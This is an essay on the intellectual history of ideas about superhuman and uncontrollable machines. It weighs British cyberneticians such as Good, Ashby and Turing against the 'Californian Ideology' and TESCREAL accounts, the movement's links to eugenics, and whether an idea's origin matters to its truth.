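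Later writers who cited Good knew his work, but it may not have changed their minds. Vinge had been writing fiction about enhanced intelligence since the 1960s and might have reached the same conclusion without Good. The citations show that Good, a British statistician, supplied the standard wording of an argument that many people now associate with California.

### What "The Californian Ideology" claims

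The best-known account that traces technological ideas to California is *The Californian Ideology* (1995), by Barbrook and Cameron of the University of Westminster in London. They described an outlook that mixed "cybernetics, free market economics, and counter-culture libertarianism". They held that it arose when former hippies and free-market conservatives agreed that information technology would free individuals and make government unnecessary. Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, note that Barbrook and Cameron traced its emergence from the 1970s.

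Their claim about California concerns politics, not superhuman machines, so evidence that British people were discussing intelligent machines in 1948 does not count against it. They criticised California's self-image, pointing out that the computer industry had depended on public money "from Colossus to EDVAC". Colossus was the British code-breaking machine at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked. They also wrote that the American government had poured billions into Californian companies through the defence budget while those companies praised the free market.

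Barbrook and Cameron discussed AI mainly in a passage about slavery. They suggested that rich white Californians depended on poorly paid workers and dreamed of replacing them with a Golem, the obedient clay servant of Jewish legend. They argued that the dream must fail because people will always have to invent, build and maintain the machines. If they are right, Good's "last invention" is impossible. But they did not discuss how machines might come to do the inventing, and AI systems now do part of this work. Turing had imagined in 1947 that computers would replace both their "masters" and their "servants", so the hope of replacing human labour was not specifically Californian.

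Barbrook did not treat the essay as a complete history of computing, and he later looked further back himself. According to Monoskop's *Richard Barbrook*, his book *Imaginary Futures* is about how ideas from the 1950s and 1960s shaped the present conception of AI. In *Polemic Becomes Canon* (Schneider, 2023), an interview about the essay, he discusses Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology* as its inspiration and describes mixed feelings about California.

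### What the TESCREAL paper claims

In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, came out of a group of overlapping ideologies. They call the group TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Torres considers transhumanism, which aims to use technology to go beyond human limits, the backbone of the group. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion, which is Good's idea.

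Gebru and Torres argue that the group's roots are older than Silicon Valley. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the thinking behind AGI to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children. In *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the movement itself to the early 1990s, with earlier roots in nineteenth-century Russia, and thinks it became enormously influential in Silicon Valley around 2015.

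In its digest of the paper, the organisation Globaia credits the British biologist Julian Huxley with popularising the word "transhumanism" in 1957. According to the digest, he developed the idea as president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, though by its own dates he had published it before he took office.

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion with Torres, Gebru mentioned California as a centre of eugenics in the twentieth century. Torres distinguished two waves. In the first, eugenicists tried to change a population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. In the second, from the 1970s, they hoped to alter individuals through genetic engineering and other new technologies. In Torres's account, modern transhumanism appeared in the late 1980s, when people combined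 these new methods with the older dream of surpassing humanity.

This account does not depend on superhuman machines being a Californian idea, so Ashby's and Turing's work does not refute it. Good's work raises a narrower difficulty, because he published the idea of an intelligence explosion, now one of the group's main beliefs, decades before the movement that Gebru and Torres describe. If he did not get it from eugenicists, at least one major part of the group has a different origin.

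### Replies to Gebru and Torres

Much of the criticism concerns the grouping itself. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but they agree on enough to argue with each other. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. But people who hold one of the seven views don't necessarily hold the rest. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

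The sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh made a related objection from the political left. In a 2023 essay, they called the TESCREAL label conspiracy thinking that turned a complicated set of philosophies into a single plot. They wanted the left to develop its own hopes for technology instead. They returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where one question was what is wrong with the acronym. The conspiracy charge seems too strong, since Gebru and Torres rely on published writings and open affiliations, and Bostrom, for example, took part in several of the movements.

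*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the dispute more neutrally. Researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, suspect that people who worry about extinction overlook harm to minorities. Some go further and say that all concerns about aligning AI with human aims are rooted in eugenics. The British record contradicts that claim, unless someone can show that Turing's and Ashby's worries about control were rooted in eugenics.

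The criticism has continued. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) contrasts the eugenicists of the last century, who wanted one human group to dominate others, with people who want digital minds to replace our species. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, Maréchal (2026) argues that mainstream discussion now treats many conclusions rooted in these beliefs as settled fact, such as the claim that AI is the most transformative technology of all time. Torres announced plans in November 2026 for an institute to oppose these ideologies, and hoped to reach newly elected members of the US Congress (*The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, 2026).

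### Slater, eugenics and the club

The Ratio Club had a connection with eugenics through its member Eliot Slater, who studied the inheritance of schizophrenia in Munich with Ernst Rüdin in the 1930s. Husbands and Holland mention this in their list of members and write that the work still underpins all respectable British and American research in psychiatric genetics. In that sentence they leave out that Rüdin was also one of the chief scientific supporters of the Nazi sterilisation law of 1933 and helped to write the official commentary on it. German doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under that law.

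Slater went to Munich in 1934 on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship. He shared the institute's interest in the inheritance of mental illness, but he was not a Nazi. He married Lydia Pasternak, a chemist at the institute who came from a Jewish family, and in 1936 he published a largely critical account of the German programme in the *Eugenics Review*, the journal of the British eugenics movement.

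None of this appears in his paper on chess computers, and his talk to the club was about logical paradoxes, which he called "hogwash". None of the club's known talk titles concerns human breeding. The record is incomplete, so members may have discussed the subject over dinner, but there is no evidence that they connected it with machines.

Other links are at least as close. Rosa Burden, whose money founded Walter's institute, was the widow of Harold Burden, a clergyman who ran a colony near Bristol for people then classed as mentally defective. He had served on the royal commission whose report led to the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913, which allowed the authorities to confine such people. Walter's tortoises came from an institute with roots in that system, though their design did not depend on it.

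Sir Charles Darwin, Turing's director at the National Physical Laboratory, was president of the Eugenics Society from 1953 to 1959, immediately before Huxley. He thought little of the idea that machines could replace human thought, which weakens the case for tracing thinking machines to eugenics. In 1962, seven years after the club's regular meetings ended, MacKay spoke on machines and societies at a London symposium, "Man and His Future", where Huxley discussed human evolution and eugenics.

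The ideas are most alike in Ashby's treatment of intelligence. Gebru and Torres criticise the modern movement for relying on IQ, and Ashby used intelligence tests to support his view that intelligence is selection. His note about a "Million I.Q. engine" also treats intelligence as a single quantity that can keep increasing. But his measure applied equally to people, thermostats and genes, and he did not use it to rank human groups or decide who should have children. The shared assumption about measurement is therefore weak evidence of a shared aim.

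### A closed room

All 21 members of the Ratio Club were men. In his founding letter Bates called for "a closed and limited membership", and the members were well connected. Barlow was a great-grandson of Charles Darwin, and Shipton's father-in-law, Clement Attlee, was prime minister when the club began. Many members had worked on radar or code-breaking. The American cybernetics group was also well connected, but it came to include social scientists such as the anthropologist Margaret Mead.

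The ideas arose among physiologists and psychiatrists rather than technology investors, but that description leaves out the mathematicians Turing and Good. Ashby was a psychiatrist, and most of the club's physiologists never predicted that machines would surpass people. None of them had a company to promote, but they did have secure positions, and they wrote more about what machines might do to humanity as a whole than about which people would suffer first. Wiener, who wrote to a trade union, paid more attention to who would suffer first.

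### Pickering's reading of British cybernetics

In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), the sociologist Andrew Pickering gives another reason why such ideas might have arisen in this setting. He argues that Walter, Ashby and their successors practised a different kind of science from the conventional kind, which tries to build an accurate picture of the world and then uses it to control things. On his reading, they treated the brain as an organ for acting in a world too complicated to know fully, which it does by trying something, meeting resistance and adjusting.

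The homeostat adapted without any model of what had changed. The builder of such a machine had to accept that it would settle into arrangements he had not chosen, which may have made it easier for him than for the designer of a calculator to imagine a machine surpassing its maker or escaping his control.

Pickering admires this approach as an alternative to science that aims at command. That description fits Ashby less well, since he imagined machines that would run whole economies. It also leaves out much of the club. Barlow wanted to measure the information that nerves carry, and Craik, whom the members admired, thought that people reason with internal models of the world. Pickering's reading is most useful for Ashby's and Walter's machines, and much less useful for Turing's programs or Good's probabilities.

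### Does the origin of an idea bear on its truth?

People on both sides of the TESCREAL dispute use history as an argument. *Against TESCREALISM* offers a parody in which someone groups democracy with fascism and communism as "Demotism", points out how many people Demotism has killed, and concludes that democracy is too dangerous to try, although the grouping proves nothing about democracy. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the same method to the critics, arguing that what they say about techno-utopian faith echoes theological and political debates of the early and middle twentieth century. Both histories could be accurate without settling whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

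An idea's origin matters more when people have to take someone's word for it. A patient should ask who profits from a medicine if the only evidence for it is the manufacturer's assurance, but can look at the results once there are good trials. Ashby's argument about chess can now be checked against results too, because programs have learned to beat their designers and anyone can play against them. The argument would be just as sound if he had been a eugenicist or an investor.

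Predictions about machines escaping control still depend partly on judgement about systems that do not yet exist, so it is reasonable to ask what the people making them want, who pays them and which possibilities they tend to overlook. Ashby had nothing to sell when he wrote his warning, which counts against the common suspicion that people talk about dangerous machines to make their products sound powerful. His example does not show that later writers were equally disinterested.

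The origin of an idea also matters when the idea is about goals, which experiments alone cannot settle. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the future of "humanity" imagined in the TESCREAL movement leaves out Black and other marginalised people. Brennan replies to Torres that the real disagreement over priorities is factual, because anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change. Brennan is right that the size of the danger is a factual question, but people who agree on it may still disagree about whose losses to prevent first and who should decide.
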